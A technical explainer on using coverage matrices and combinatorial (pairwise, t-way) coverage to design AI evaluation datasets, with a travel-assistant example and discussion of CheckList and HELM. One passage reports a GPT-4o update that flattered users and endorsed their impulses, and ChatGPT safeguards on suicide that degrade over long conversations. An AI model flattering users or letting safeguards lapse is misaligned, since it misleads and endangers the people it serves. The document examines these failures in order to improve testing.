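# Coverage matrices for AI evaluation datasets, and finding the failure dimensions they miss

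## What a coverage matrix is and what it can miss

People usually test an AI system with an evaluation dataset, which is a set of inputs and a way to decide whether the system's output for each one is acceptable. A coverage matrix is a table for planning and counting those inputs. The dataset's builders choose a few properties that should vary across the inputs, list the values each property can take, and count the inputs for every combination of values. CheckList, a method for testing language software, and HELM, a large benchmark suite for language models, both use grids like this.

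*What is the best approach for generating synthetic data?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) warns that a language model asked to "give me test queries" returns generic, repetitive ones. Listing combinations in a coverage matrix forces some variety, but only across the properties in the matrix. A system can fail badly along a property that nobody included, and the matrix will still look complete.

### Terms, and a travel assistant

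Consider an invented assistant that books travel by chat. Its testers settle on four properties.

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Request type (5) | book a trip; move a booking to another date; cancel; claim a refund; ask about baggage |
| Language (4) | English; Spanish; Hindi; Swahili |
| Customer experience (3) | first-time; occasional; frequent traveller |
| Message condition (3) | clean; misspelt; missing a detail |

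Each property is a dimension, and each entry in its list is a value. A cell combines one value from each dimension, such as a first-time customer claiming a refund in Swahili with spelling mistakes. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 cells. A fifth dimension with two values would double that to 360. Because the number of cells grows so quickly, testers often use covering arrays, which are smaller sets of tests that still contain every pair (or triple) of values.

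A slice is any group of items that share a describable property and that testers can score separately. Every cell is a slice. "All Swahili refund claims" is also a slice, and it covers nine cells. "All conversations longer than twenty messages" is another, but testers can't identify it using this matrix.

*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) formalizes the idea. A pattern is a list with one entry per dimension, either a value or an X for "unspecified". Swahili refund claims would be (refund, Swahili, X, X). The coverage of a pattern is the number of items that match it, and a pattern is uncovered if its coverage falls below a chosen threshold. Any narrower pattern inside an uncovered one is also uncovered, so the paper's algorithms report only the broadest uncovered patterns. A gap that spans nine cells therefore appears as one line. A human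 expert has to choose the dimensions and rule out unrealistic combinations.

A failure category is a named kind of wrong output, such as "booked the wrong date" or "promised a refund the airline does not give". A failure dimension is a dimension along which the failure rate changes, whether or not the matrix contains it. If the assistant fails more often in Hindi than in English, language is a failure dimension, and "booked the wrong date" may be the failure category. A taxonomy is a structured set of categories that testers have fixed for classifying inputs, risks or failures, so readers can't tell from the word alone which of these it classifies.

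Asudeh and colleagues leave target labels out of their coverage counts. Similarly, it makes sense to leave the assistant's errors out of a coverage matrix. Testers can choose to write forty refund claims in Hindi, but they have to run the assistant to find out how often it gets a date wrong.

OpenAI has published a real case of a missing failure category and one of a failure dimension. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its offline evaluations generally looked good, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy. Sycophancy was therefore a missing failure category, and more varied inputs would not have been enough because no deployment test scored the outputs for flattery. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes safeguards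 that work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, then give an answer that breaches the safeguards many messages later. Testers already knew to look for unsafe answers about suicide, so the failure dimension in this case is conversation length.

### Three kinds of gap

An empty cell is an easy gap to find and deal with. If the dataset has no item in which a frequent traveller cancels in Hindi with a misspelt message, the table has a zero there, and somebody can write the item or strike out the cell.

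A cell can also hold too few items, or items that are too similar. A count of six is not informative until someone decides how many items are enough. Asudeh and colleagues have the user set this threshold, with about 30 as a rule of thumb. Similarity is harder to spot, since thirty paraphrases of one Swahili refund claim still count as thirty items. The items may also be written in bad Swahili, as hamel.dev's *Are there scenarios where synthetic data may not be reliable?* (2025) cautions that model-written samples in low-resource languages (those with little text to train on) are often unrealistic, and that evaluations built on them will not reflect actual performance.

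The third gap is a dimension missing from the matrix. The matrix has no cells for that dimension, so no zero appears to reveal the gap. Of the three gaps, only the empty cell is visible from the table alone.

### A failure that no cell shows

The numbers in this example are invented. Some customers change their request midway: they ask for a Friday flight, and once the assistant has found one they decide on Saturday. (This is separate from the request type "move a booking". A customer can start with any of the five requests and then have second thoughts.) Suppose such customers make up 4% of conversations and the assistant fails them 60% of the time, while it fails everybody else 3% of the time. The overall failure rate is

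0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.03 = 0.0528,

or about 5.3%. The 4% of conversations with a change of mind produce about 45% of all the failures.

Suppose the testers fill the matrix with real conversations, and the customers who change their minds are spread evenly over it. Every cell then has a failure rate of about 5.3%, allowing for chance variation, and none stands out. The testers would reasonably conclude that the assistant is slightly unreliable at everything. A cell of 30 conversations would contain, on average, only 1.2 in which the customer changes their mind, which is easy to overlook.

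If the testers write the conversations themselves and never think of such a customer, every cell comes out at 3%. The failure doesn't appear in the matrix, and the overall rate is too low.

The matrix does better when the missing property is correlated with a dimension it contains. Suppose the five request types are equally common and all the changes of mind occur among customers moving a booking. Then one in five of the conversations about moving a booking includes a change of mind, and the failure rate for that request type is 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.03 = 14.4%, against 3% for the other four. The testers would notice the difference, but they might look for its cause in the rebooking tool rather than in the changes of mind.

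*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) discusses the same problem for evaluations that report performance separately for different groups of people. It describes three ways to handle a factor other than the ones under study: let it vary as it does in use, hold it constant, or vary it on purpose and report results for each value. Testers who have never thought of a factor do one of the first two by accident. Poor lighting, for example, hurts face detection more for people with darker skin, so holding lighting constant by testing only in good light hides that disparity.

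### Absent dimensions in real evaluations

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87 (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing). A radiologist reviewing the errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a visible drain and 0.77 for those without one. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected patients already being treated, while the model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives are at risk.

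Labelling more subclasses in advance helps, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that it is limited by the understanding of whoever defines the labels. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes the related criticism that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the metadata developers have.

The customer who changes their mind also represents a real difficulty for models. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) converted existing benchmark tasks into conversations in which the user revises or withdraws parts of the request, and kept each task's original grader. Eight models fully solved between 58% and 64% of 125 tasks when given the final request directly, but only between 18% and 26% in the hardest conversations. Those conversations are long, but length alone lowered the mean score only slightly, from 0.778 for a single turn to 0.734 in a control with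 the same number of turns and no revisions. The matching conversations with revisions had a mean score of 0.469.

This stress test uses far more frequent revisions than any airline is likely to see, and it does not estimate how common the failure is. Two of the results are also milder for a booking assistant. In a calibration study, scores on one family of tool-use tasks rose as the number of revisions increased. In a live environment that included travel services, the partial-credit score fell by 0.103, while the rate of full completion did not change. The environment's original script hid even that drop, because it had the simulated user restate the final request at the end.

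Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, found much the same with a mixture of late details, revisions and switches of task. After six such changes GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics, though only from 86% to 80% on software engineering. They call the ability to follow a changing request "invisible to static evaluation". Models can also differ widely along this dimension. Rana, Man and colleagues (2025), in *AgentChangeBench*, tested models that newer ones have since replaced, and on airline tasks GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of goal changes and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. ("Recovered" here means only that the model acknowledged the new goal and did not hand the customer to a human.)

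The omitted property can also be common. *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding assistants, compared the usual simulated user, who writes clearly and diagnoses the problem correctly, with 13,530 observed sessions. Only 19% of the sessions opened with a user like that. Three of the four assistants in a direct comparison scored higher with this ideal user, and the size of the shift varied between assistants, so simulating only ideal users inflates some assistants' scores more than others'.

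Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, make a similar criticism of booking and airline tests. When they simulated customers who ask for unavailable services, wander off topic, lose patience or send incomplete messages, agents did markedly worse. Of these four behaviours, the matrix above includes only incomplete messages.

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder instead of a hand-made list. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into separate features. The paper compares how strongly each concept is active in a benchmark with the average concept there, and marks a concept as missing if its coverage is close to zero across the whole suite. This can find omissions nobody thought to check for, but only among the concepts in the autoencoder's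 own list. The system also doesn't necessarily fail on the concepts a benchmark lacks.

### What the sample is for

The testers would need different samples to estimate how often the assistant fails in use, to check whether it fails more in Swahili than in English, and to find failures they haven't noticed yet.

A sample used to estimate the average failure rate in use should resemble use, either because it is a random draw of real conversations or because it has been reweighted to match them. A sample used to compare slices should contain enough of each slice. Suppose, with a new set of invented numbers, that English makes up 85% of traffic and fails 2% of the time, while the other three languages make up 5% each and fail 10% of the time. The failure rate in use is 3.2%, but a dataset with equal numbers from each language would overestimate it at 8%. However, a random draw of 400 conversations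 would contain only about 20 in Swahili, with perhaps two failures, which is too few to compare languages. A balanced dataset of the same size would contain 100.

Barocas and colleagues say that a confirmatory evaluation, which is meant to give conclusive evidence about general differences between groups, needs data roughly balanced across those groups. Their main example is Gender Shades, a study of commercial gender classifiers. Gender Shades found that women with darker skin made up 7.4% of one existing face dataset and 4.4% of another, so the researchers built their own from portraits of parliamentarians from six countries.

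Discovery requires inputs unlike those already tried. Red teaming, for example, is the deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. If testers write 50 awkward conversations and the assistant fails 20, the 40% failure rate mostly reflects how awkward the testers made the conversations. Husain and Shankar make the broader point that synthetic data can't be used to determine how common a failure is in production. A discovery sample can, however, supply the next hypothesis. Once someone finds the customer who changes their mind, "changes request midway: yes or no" can become a fifth dimension. A balanced sample can then measure the difference it makes, and a random sample of real conversations can show how many customers it affects.

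A coverage matrix with the same number of examples in every cell is a tool for comparing slices. Its overall average equals the failure rate in use only if all the cells are equally common in use or fail equally often, but people often read it as that rate regardless.

### Stating the choices

None of these decisions has a neutral default, so a reader needs to know how the testers made them. *Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists seven: the setting, the type of task, the source of inputs, the style of interaction, the duration, the type of metric and the scoring method. (It calls these decisions "dimensions", a different sense of the word from the one used here.) *Eval Factsheets* (2025) groups the decisions under five headings. There is no agreed list. Dow and colleagues say some evaluations may need dimensions they have not identified,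 and *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of the field, says its own taxonomy reflects subjective judgments.

The statement for a coverage matrix should give at least the purpose of the sample, the reason for each dimension, the combinations the testers excluded and the source of the items. It should also list what the testers held constant. For example, a reader who sees that "each test consists of one customer message" can work out that the dataset has no cases where a customer changes their mind in a later message.

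## Choosing the dimensions and writing the test items

Before choosing any dimensions, the testers should write down the decision that the evaluation will inform. Suppose the airline wants to know whether the travel assistant is ready to launch in Swahili. Language then has to be a dimension, and so does request type, because Swahili speakers need to do everything that English speakers can. If the airline is instead choosing between two models to run the assistant, it needs dimensions on which the models probably differ. A dimension that is equally hard for both models adds work without helping the airline choose.

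### Picking dimensions and values

Candidate dimensions come from requirements (such as the refund policy), known failures and records of real use. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, tested in-car assistants that recommend restaurants and other venues, including one from BMW. They took content dimensions such as cuisine and rating from a database of venues. For style dimensions such as politeness and slang, they reviewed real user interactions and talked to BMW's experts. They also included dropped words, fillers like "hm" and words replaced by others that sound the same, to imitate natural speech and speech-recognition errors.

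Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) had an easier job in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* because their subjects, machine learning and finance, have textbooks. They turned the parts of each book into broad areas and the chapters into competencies, which took an expert only a few hours. An airline's closest equivalent is its customer service manual, which covers only the questions customers are expected to ask.

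A team with no users yet can start from guesses about failures. Husain and Shankar advise people who have no such guesses to use the application extensively, or recruit friends to use it, and then choose dimensions that target the likely failures. A candidate dimension is worth keeping if somebody can explain why varying it might change the assistant's behavior. Language easily meets this test, but the day of the week probably doesn't unless the refund desk closes at weekends. Because this rule excludes every dimension whose effect nobody suspects, the testers should keep a list of rejected candidates and check it when they can't explain a failure.

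Husain and Shankar also recommend fixing obvious problems before generating tests for them. If the assistant's instructions never mention baggage, the airline doesn't need to fill 36 cells with baggage questions to learn that the answers are poor.

A pilot can also justify dropping a value. Islam and colleagues found that their easy and medium problems were overwhelmingly straightforward and did little to separate the models, so they kept only the hard ones. That is sensible for comparing models but not for testing the travel assistant, because the airline would want to know if the assistant fails at something easy.

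Each value needs a definition that two people would apply in the same way. For example, the testers might define a frequent traveller as someone who has taken at least six trips in the past year. The assistant also has to be able to tell which value applies. "Cancel my flight to Nairobi" could come from a novice or a frequent traveller, so the item tests the effect of customer experience only if it includes an account history or wording that reveals that experience.

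Definitions also determine which combinations are impossible. If "first-time" means the customer has never booked, they have nothing to move, cancel or claim a refund for, which rules out 36 of the 180 cells (3 request types × 4 languages × 3 message conditions). If it means the customer is on their first booking, all 36 are possible. The testers should probably choose the first-booking definition, because new customers with a problem need help most.

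### Making the tuples

Husain and Shankar call a combination of values a tuple, so each tuple identifies one cell. They generate test requests in two steps. First, the testers write 20 tuples by hand, which helps them understand the problem, and a language model then produces more. Then, in a separate prompt, a model turns each tuple into a request in ordinary language. Husain and Shankar say this separation avoids repetitive phrasing. It also labels every request with its tuple, so the testers can count the requests in each cell.

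Testers can list every combination and remove the invalid ones, which is called a filtered cross product, or they can have a model propose tuples directly. Husain and Shankar prefer the cross product when most combinations are valid, because it guarantees that edge cases are included, and direct generation when many are invalid. Direct generation produces more realistic tuples, but they tend to be generic and to miss rare scenarios.

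The cross product fails when there are too many dimensions. Listing 180 cells is easy, but the 13 features in the navigation tests of Sorokin and colleagues have 11,664,000 combinations. Filtering can also fail, because a model told to remove "unrealistic" tuples may well remove the rare ones that the cross product was meant to include, such as a frequent traveller asking about baggage in misspelt Hindi. Removing only contradictions, and recording a reason for each removal, is safer.

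Sorokin and colleagues use written rules to remove conflicting values from a tuple. If the driver wants a car repair shop, for example, a rule deletes the type of food and keeps the rest. Car repair tuples that differed only in type of food then become identical, so testers who use such rules should count their cells after applying them. In a separate test of unsafe answers, Sorokin and colleagues applied no rules because they saw no clear conflicts that they could remove without introducing bias.

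Direct generation fails less visibly. A model that proposes a hundred tuples for the travel assistant might return many English bookings and no Swahili refund claims, though each tuple would look reasonable. The testers can catch this by counting the tuples against the full table and writing the missing ones by hand. Strick van Linschoten (2025), in *Error analysis to find failure modes*, summarizes a version from Husain and Shankar's course that uses at least three dimensions, 50 combinations and 100 requests, with somebody removing the nonsensical ones after each step. One of the common pitfalls he lists is tuples that are too narrow to cover the real range of use, which counting can't catch.

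### Turning tuples into requests

Here are two tuples for the travel assistant and a request for each.

| Tuple | Request |
|---|---|
| Move a booking; English; frequent traveller; missing a detail | "Can you push my Lisbon flight to later that week? Aisle seat, same as always." |
| Claim a refund; Spanish; first-time; misspelt | "Ola, es mi primer biaje con ustedes y cancelaron el buelo. ¿Como pido que me debuelban el dinero?" |

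The English request leaves out the new date, and "same as always" shows that the customer flies often. The Spanish one means "Hello, it's my first trip with you and you cancelled the flight. How do I ask for my money back?" Its spelling mistakes are ones that Spanish speakers make, since *b* and *v* sound the same and *h* is silent. A model that has instructions to "add typos" may swap letters at random, which tests something else. (Sorokin and colleagues treat sound-alike words and character-level typos as separate features.)

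The instructions for this step can also fix a dimension by accident. The prompt that Sorokin and colleagues use for navigation requests contains the tuple, definitions of the less obvious values, ten examples and a limit of 12 words. Because of the limit, no driver in the tests rambles, but the list of features doesn't show this.

Filling a cell with several requests is harder than it looks. A model that has to write three clean English refund claims from first-time customers could easily produce these:

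- "You cancelled my flight to Rome. How do I get a refund?"
- "You cancelled my Paris flight. Can I have my money back?"
- "Hi, you cancelled my flight to Madrid and I'd like a refund, please."

All three requests test the same situation, and none shows that the customer is new. None involves a customer who fell ill before the trip, paid twice by accident, flew half of a return ticket or claimed on behalf of a child. A simple fix is to list different situations first and then write one request for each.

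Software can remove some of the repetition. Sorokin and colleagues convert each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and discard requests whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.8 to another request's (embeddings that point in the same direction score 1). Islam and colleagues show the model every question they already accepted from the same chapter, tell it to avoid near-duplicates, and then apply a similarity filter.

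Islam and colleagues look for duplicates within a chapter, and testers with a coverage matrix should look within a cell. A clean request and its misspelt version are similar on purpose, and a filter that compares items across the whole dataset might delete one of them. A filter can also miss three differently worded versions of the same situation, so someone still has to read the items.

### Checking that an item belongs in its cell

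Husain and Shankar's own example shows why this check is necessary. For a recipe app, they turn the tuple (Vegan, Italian, Multi-step) into "I need a dairy-free lasagna recipe that I can prep the day before." A beef lasagne without cheese would satisfy that request, so it doesn't test whether the app can find vegan recipes. Sorokin and colleagues' example, "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4", keeps every value in its tuple, but it is hard to imagine a driver saying it. The reviewer has to check that the request matches the tuple and that a user could plausibly send it.

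In the navigation study, two domain experts who had not helped develop the tool reviewed 50 generated requests and judged 93.5% of them valid on average. At that rate, a set of 180 requests would contain about 12 invalid ones. An easy way to find them is to show a colleague the requests without the tuples and ask which values each one has. If the colleague's answers differ from the tuple, either the request is in the wrong cell or the values are too vague.

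Islam and colleagues found that questions a model wrote directly from a chapter were often only superficially related to it. They now have the model first work out the steps of a solution using concepts from the chapter, then write a question that needs those steps. A different model checks the result. Experts then solved a random 10% of the problems and found wrong answers in the key for 3% of the machine learning problems and none of the finance ones. They also inspected problems that a top model had got wrong, since the error is sometimes in the answer key.

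### CheckList and its user study

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, which borrows from software engineering the practice of testing what a system does without looking inside it. The rows of its matrix are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation and understanding the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers.
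- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the name of a city, and fails if the output changes.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet, for example, shouldn't make its sentiment more positive.

The columns therefore describe ways of checking, whereas every dimension in the travel matrix describes the input. Invariance and directional tests don't need a correct answer for each item, so testers can run them on unlabelled text from real users.

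These are some of the failure rates for Google's sentiment analysis service in late 2019:

| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Named entities | 0.0% | 20.8% | not applicable |
| Negation | 76.4% | not applicable | not applicable |

The service passed all the simple tests of named entities, but its output changed in about a fifth of the cases when the testers swapped one location for another. Testers who ran only the simple tests would have concluded that it handled names perfectly.

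Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a small experiment on whether CheckList helps people find failures. They gave 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Six of them had no further help, six had short descriptions of the capabilities, and six had the descriptions and a tool that produces many test cases by filling the blanks in a template. All of them wrote only minimum functionality tests. The averages per person were:

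| | Unaided | Capabilities only | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the list. People with only the list found 2.5 times as many bugs as the unaided group. Ribeiro and colleagues remark that people without templates often missed bugs because their test cases lacked variety, even when they were testing the right concept. This is plausible, but templates gave people about 40 times as many cases per test and raised the average only from 5.5 bugs to 6.2. With six people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. Templates also change only the words in the blanks, so the 198 cases in a test can all be nearly identical.

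A "bug" is a test whose failures the participant rated at least 3 out of 5 for severity. The bug counts are slightly imprecise because one underlying fault can count twice if it shows up in two tests. The severity ratings look reliable, because a new person who rated the same bugs gave nearly identical totals.

A slice with many examples can still hide a failure. Film-review sentences containing negation made up 18% of a standard validation set, and two research models were 91.5% and 93.9% accurate on them, but both models failed simple negation tests.

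People can also add to the list. When Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment analysis service, the team found many previously unknown bugs in a product it had already tested heavily. It also proposed capabilities that weren't on the list, such as handling texts of different lengths. The session had no control group, so the team might have made some of these discoveries in any session spent looking for bugs.

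According to *AutoTestForge* (2025), HateCheck applies CheckList's approach to hate speech detection, M2C extends it to language features in 12 diverse languages, and TestAug and SynthEval use language models to reduce the work. *AutoTestForge* also criticizes CheckList because its templates are complex to design and it captures interactions between capabilities poorly.

### HELM and the gaps its taxonomy shows

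A coverage matrix lists only what the testers plan to cover. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) also described the space of possible tests before they selected any. Their taxonomy defines a scenario by its task (such as summarization), domain and language, and defines the domain by the kind of text, who produced it and when. The taxonomy also covers metrics, such as accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They then chose 16 core scenarios and seven groups of metrics, and measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and metric group.

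Liang and colleagues claim that comparing the benchmark with the taxonomy shows what the benchmark lacks. This works well for languages. The taxonomy includes language and the original benchmark covered only English, so the gap was obvious. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which built HELM, later filled a small part of that gap with an Arabic leaderboard (*HELM Arabic*, 2025).

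However, Liang and colleagues' chapter on what is missing includes gaps that nobody could have found by subtraction, such as copywriting, which start-ups were already selling as a service. The taxonomy's tasks came from the tracks of a 2022 computational linguistics conference, and copywriting wasn't among them. Liang and colleagues admit that people cannot imagine the full range of tasks until they see the technology that makes them possible. They also left out where and how a text was produced, for example by hand or by transcribing speech, though they note that both may be relevant.

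Subtraction can also miss untested combinations. Liang and colleagues aimed to cover tasks, domains and languages separately for practical reasons, and warn that this may hide interactions. A reader could confirm that every task and every domain was covered without noticing that nobody had tested toxicity detection on text by marginalized groups.

Even a filled place in the taxonomy may contain very little. The core scenarios, for example, cover sentiment analysis with a single dataset of film reviews. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) similarly criticizes the original HELM's datasets for lacking systematic variation. A model that does well on one summarization dataset may also be able to summarize academic papers, but its score is weak evidence of that.

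So the claim holds only for what the taxonomy contains. A taxonomy that included French would show that the travel matrix has no French requests, but it wouldn't reveal the customers who change their minds.

Researchers still cite CheckList and HELM. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) uses both to argue that teams should build evaluations to last instead of improvising them at the end of a project. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, credits HELM with making the coverage of scenarios and metrics an explicit design problem.

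According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained HELM on a best-effort basis since June 1, 2026. The code and leaderboards remain available, but existing scenarios may break as the outside services they rely on change. The maintainers will not add new features or evaluations, so other people will have to fill any remaining gaps in the taxonomy.

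## Covering combinations of dimensions without testing them all

Every new dimension multiplies the number of cells in a coverage matrix. Suppose the testers of the travel assistant add the customer's device (phone or computer), the length of the conversation (short, medium or long), whether the customer changes their mind, and how they paid (card, voucher or points). The 180 cells become 180 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 6,480. If writing and checking an item takes ten minutes, filling every cell with one item takes 1,080 hours.

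For decades, software testers have had more combinations of inputs than they could test. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs that can each take 10 values. It has 10²⁰ possible settings, and most budgets allow a few hundred tests. Testers usually settle for including every pair (or triple) of values in at least one test. For this device, one tool covers every pair in only 180 tests.

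### t-way coverage

A t-way combination takes t of the dimensions and gives each one a value. "Swahili, misspelt" is a 2-way combination, or pair, and "Swahili, misspelt, refund" is a 3-way combination. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the t-way coverage of a dataset D as

C_t(D) = |D_t| / |U_t|,

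where D_t is the set of t-way combinations that appear in at least one item of D, U_t is the set of all valid ones, and the bars mean "the number of". To find the number of pairs in the travel matrix, the testers multiply the numbers of values for each two dimensions and add the results:

5×4 + 5×3 + 5×3 + 4×3 + 4×3 + 3×3 = 83.

An item with four dimensions covers six pairs of values at once, so a small dataset can cover many pairs. A covering array of strength t is a set of items with 100% t-way coverage.

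*Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows how few tests are needed to cover every pair of settings. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 combinations, but six tests can include every combination of settings for any two switches. In general, N tests are enough for as many switches as there are ways to choose ⌈N/2⌉ things from N − 1, where ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up, so ten tests are enough for 126 switches.

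### Twenty cases for 180 cells

The travel matrix needs at least 20 cases, because there are 20 pairs of a request type and a language and each case contains only one of them. Twenty is also enough. Number the values of each dimension from 0 in the order used so far, so that request type a runs from 0 (book) to 4 (baggage) and language b from 0 (English) to 3 (Swahili). For each a and b, write one case with

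- customer experience c = (a + b) mod 3
- message condition d = (a + 2b) mod 3

where "mod 3" means the remainder after dividing by 3. This gives the following cases.

| | English | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | first-time, clean | occasional, missing detail | frequent, misspelt | first-time, clean |
| Move | occasional, misspelt | frequent, clean | first-time, missing detail | occasional, misspelt |
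| Cancel | frequent, missing detail | first-time, misspelt | occasional, clean | frequent, missing detail |
| Refund | first-time, clean | occasional, missing detail | frequent, misspelt | first-time, clean |
| Baggage | occasional, misspelt | frequent, clean | first-time, missing detail | occasional, misspelt |

Every request type appears with every language by construction. Along each row, a stays fixed while b takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, so a + b and a + 2b each leave every possible remainder when divided by 3. Each request type therefore appears with all three levels of experience and all three message conditions. The same argument applies to each column, so each language also appears with all of them.

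That leaves the nine pairs of experience and message condition. Subtracting the formula for c from the formula for d gives b = d − c, and substituting back gives a = 2c − d, both mod 3. Every choice of c and d therefore gives a value from 0 to 2 for both a and b, so all nine pairs appear and the 20 cases contain all 83 pairs.

They do much worse on triples. There are 60 + 60 + 45 + 36 = 201 of them:

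| Dimensions | Triples | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| Request, language, experience | 60 | 20 |
| Request, language, message | 60 | 20 |
| Request, experience, message | 45 | 15 |
| Language, experience, message | 36 | 12 |
| Total | 201 | 67 |

The first two rows have 20 because each case has a different pair of request and language. In the third row, each request type has only three different pairs of experience and message, because its English and Swahili cases share one. In the fourth row, each language also has only three different pairs, because requests 0 and 3 share one, as do requests 1 and 4. The 3-way coverage is 67/201, or one third.

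In the Swahili column, first-time customers always write cleanly, occasional ones always misspell and frequent travellers always leave out a detail. The cases contain the pairs "Swahili, misspelt", "Swahili, first-time" and "first-time, misspelt", but never all three values together, so they won't reveal a failure that occurs only with misspelt Swahili from first-time customers.

Covering every triple takes a minimum of 60 cases here. The testers can reach that minimum by listing every combination of request, language and experience and setting the message condition to (a + b + c) mod 3, where a, b and c number the values of those three dimensions. Since there are only 180 cells, they might consider writing a case for each one. Covering only pairs saves more when there are eight dimensions, because the number of cells rises to 6,480 but no two dimensions have more than 20 pairs of values.

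### Combinations that cannot occur

Impossible combinations don't count as gaps. If the testers define "first-time" as never having booked, it can't be paired with moving, cancelling or refunds, which rules out three pairs and leaves 80.

Four of the 20 cases contain an invalid pair. If the testers delete those cases, they also lose ten valid pairs, and coverage drops to 70 of the 80 valid pairs, or 87.5%. Some losses are obvious, such as refund claims in Swahili. Others are harder to notice, such as misspelt messages in Spanish and misspelt messages from first-time customers. A different set of 20 cases covers all 80 valid pairs, so the testers should enter the constraints into a covering-array tool, such as ACTS or PICT, before it generates the cases.

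Constraints make the smallest array harder to find. For on-off switches without constraints the answer is known, but Serra and colleagues note that forbidding some pairs makes the problem NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Most tools use approximate methods and may return a few more cases than necessary, which rarely matters much for an evaluation dataset.

Constraints can also imply other constraints. Suppose the airline offers Swahili only by voice, and voice messages are never misspelt. Then "Swahili, misspelt" is impossible, though nobody wrote that rule down. In other cases a constraint removes cells but no pairs. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 36 combinations of operating system, browser, network and database. A constraint on three of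 these dimensions removes two combinations, but every pair is still possible, and nine tests cover all the pairs.

Each combination marked invalid also shrinks the denominator of the coverage formula, so testers can raise their coverage by calling a difficult combination "unrealistic" instead of writing a test for it. Readers can check for this only if the testers publish their exclusions.

### Comparing the combinations in two datasets

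Often the airline will care less about all valid combinations than about the ones in last month's conversations. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure for comparing two machine learning datasets in this way, called set-difference coverage. For datasets A and B it is

SD_t(A, B) = |A_t \ B_t| / |A_t|,

where A_t \ B_t is the set of t-way combinations that appear in A but not in B. A value of 0 means that B contains all of A's combinations, and 1 means that it contains none of them.

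Suppose the real conversations contain the 20 combinations in the table above, and the evaluation dataset contains all of them except those in the Swahili column. The conversations have 83 pairs and the dataset has 72. The 11 missing pairs are Swahili with each of the five request types, three levels of experience and three message conditions, so SD₂(conversations, dataset) = 11/83, or about 13%. SD₂(dataset, conversations) is 0, because every pair in the dataset also appears in the conversations.

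The measure counts each combination once, so it would be 13% whether Swahili made up a twentieth of the traffic or half of it. It also requires labels for the same dimensions in both datasets. If nobody has labelled changes of mind, the set difference can be 0 even when customers change their minds much more often in one dataset than in the other.

Testers can also use the missing combinations to choose new items. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (Katragadda, Cody and colleagues, 2023) prioritises unlabelled examples that contain many combinations missing from the labelled set. The paper uses this method to choose training data, but the airline could use it to choose real conversations to add to its evaluation.

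Results from Cody and colleagues suggest that the measure can help predict where a model fails. They trained a classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by the digit, whether the digit has a closed loop, how dense the ink is, and the image's region in a map produced by another neural network. At 45 degrees of rotation, the classifier was right on 49% of images whose pairs of these values all appeared in the training data, and on 18% of images with at least one new pair. At 15 degrees, the figures were 96% and 81%.

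Those large differences depended on the fourth dimension. Without it, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error, because rotating a digit barely changes its density or its loop. The measure worked once the description included a dimension that changes with rotation, but a tester who had never thought of rotation might have left that dimension out.

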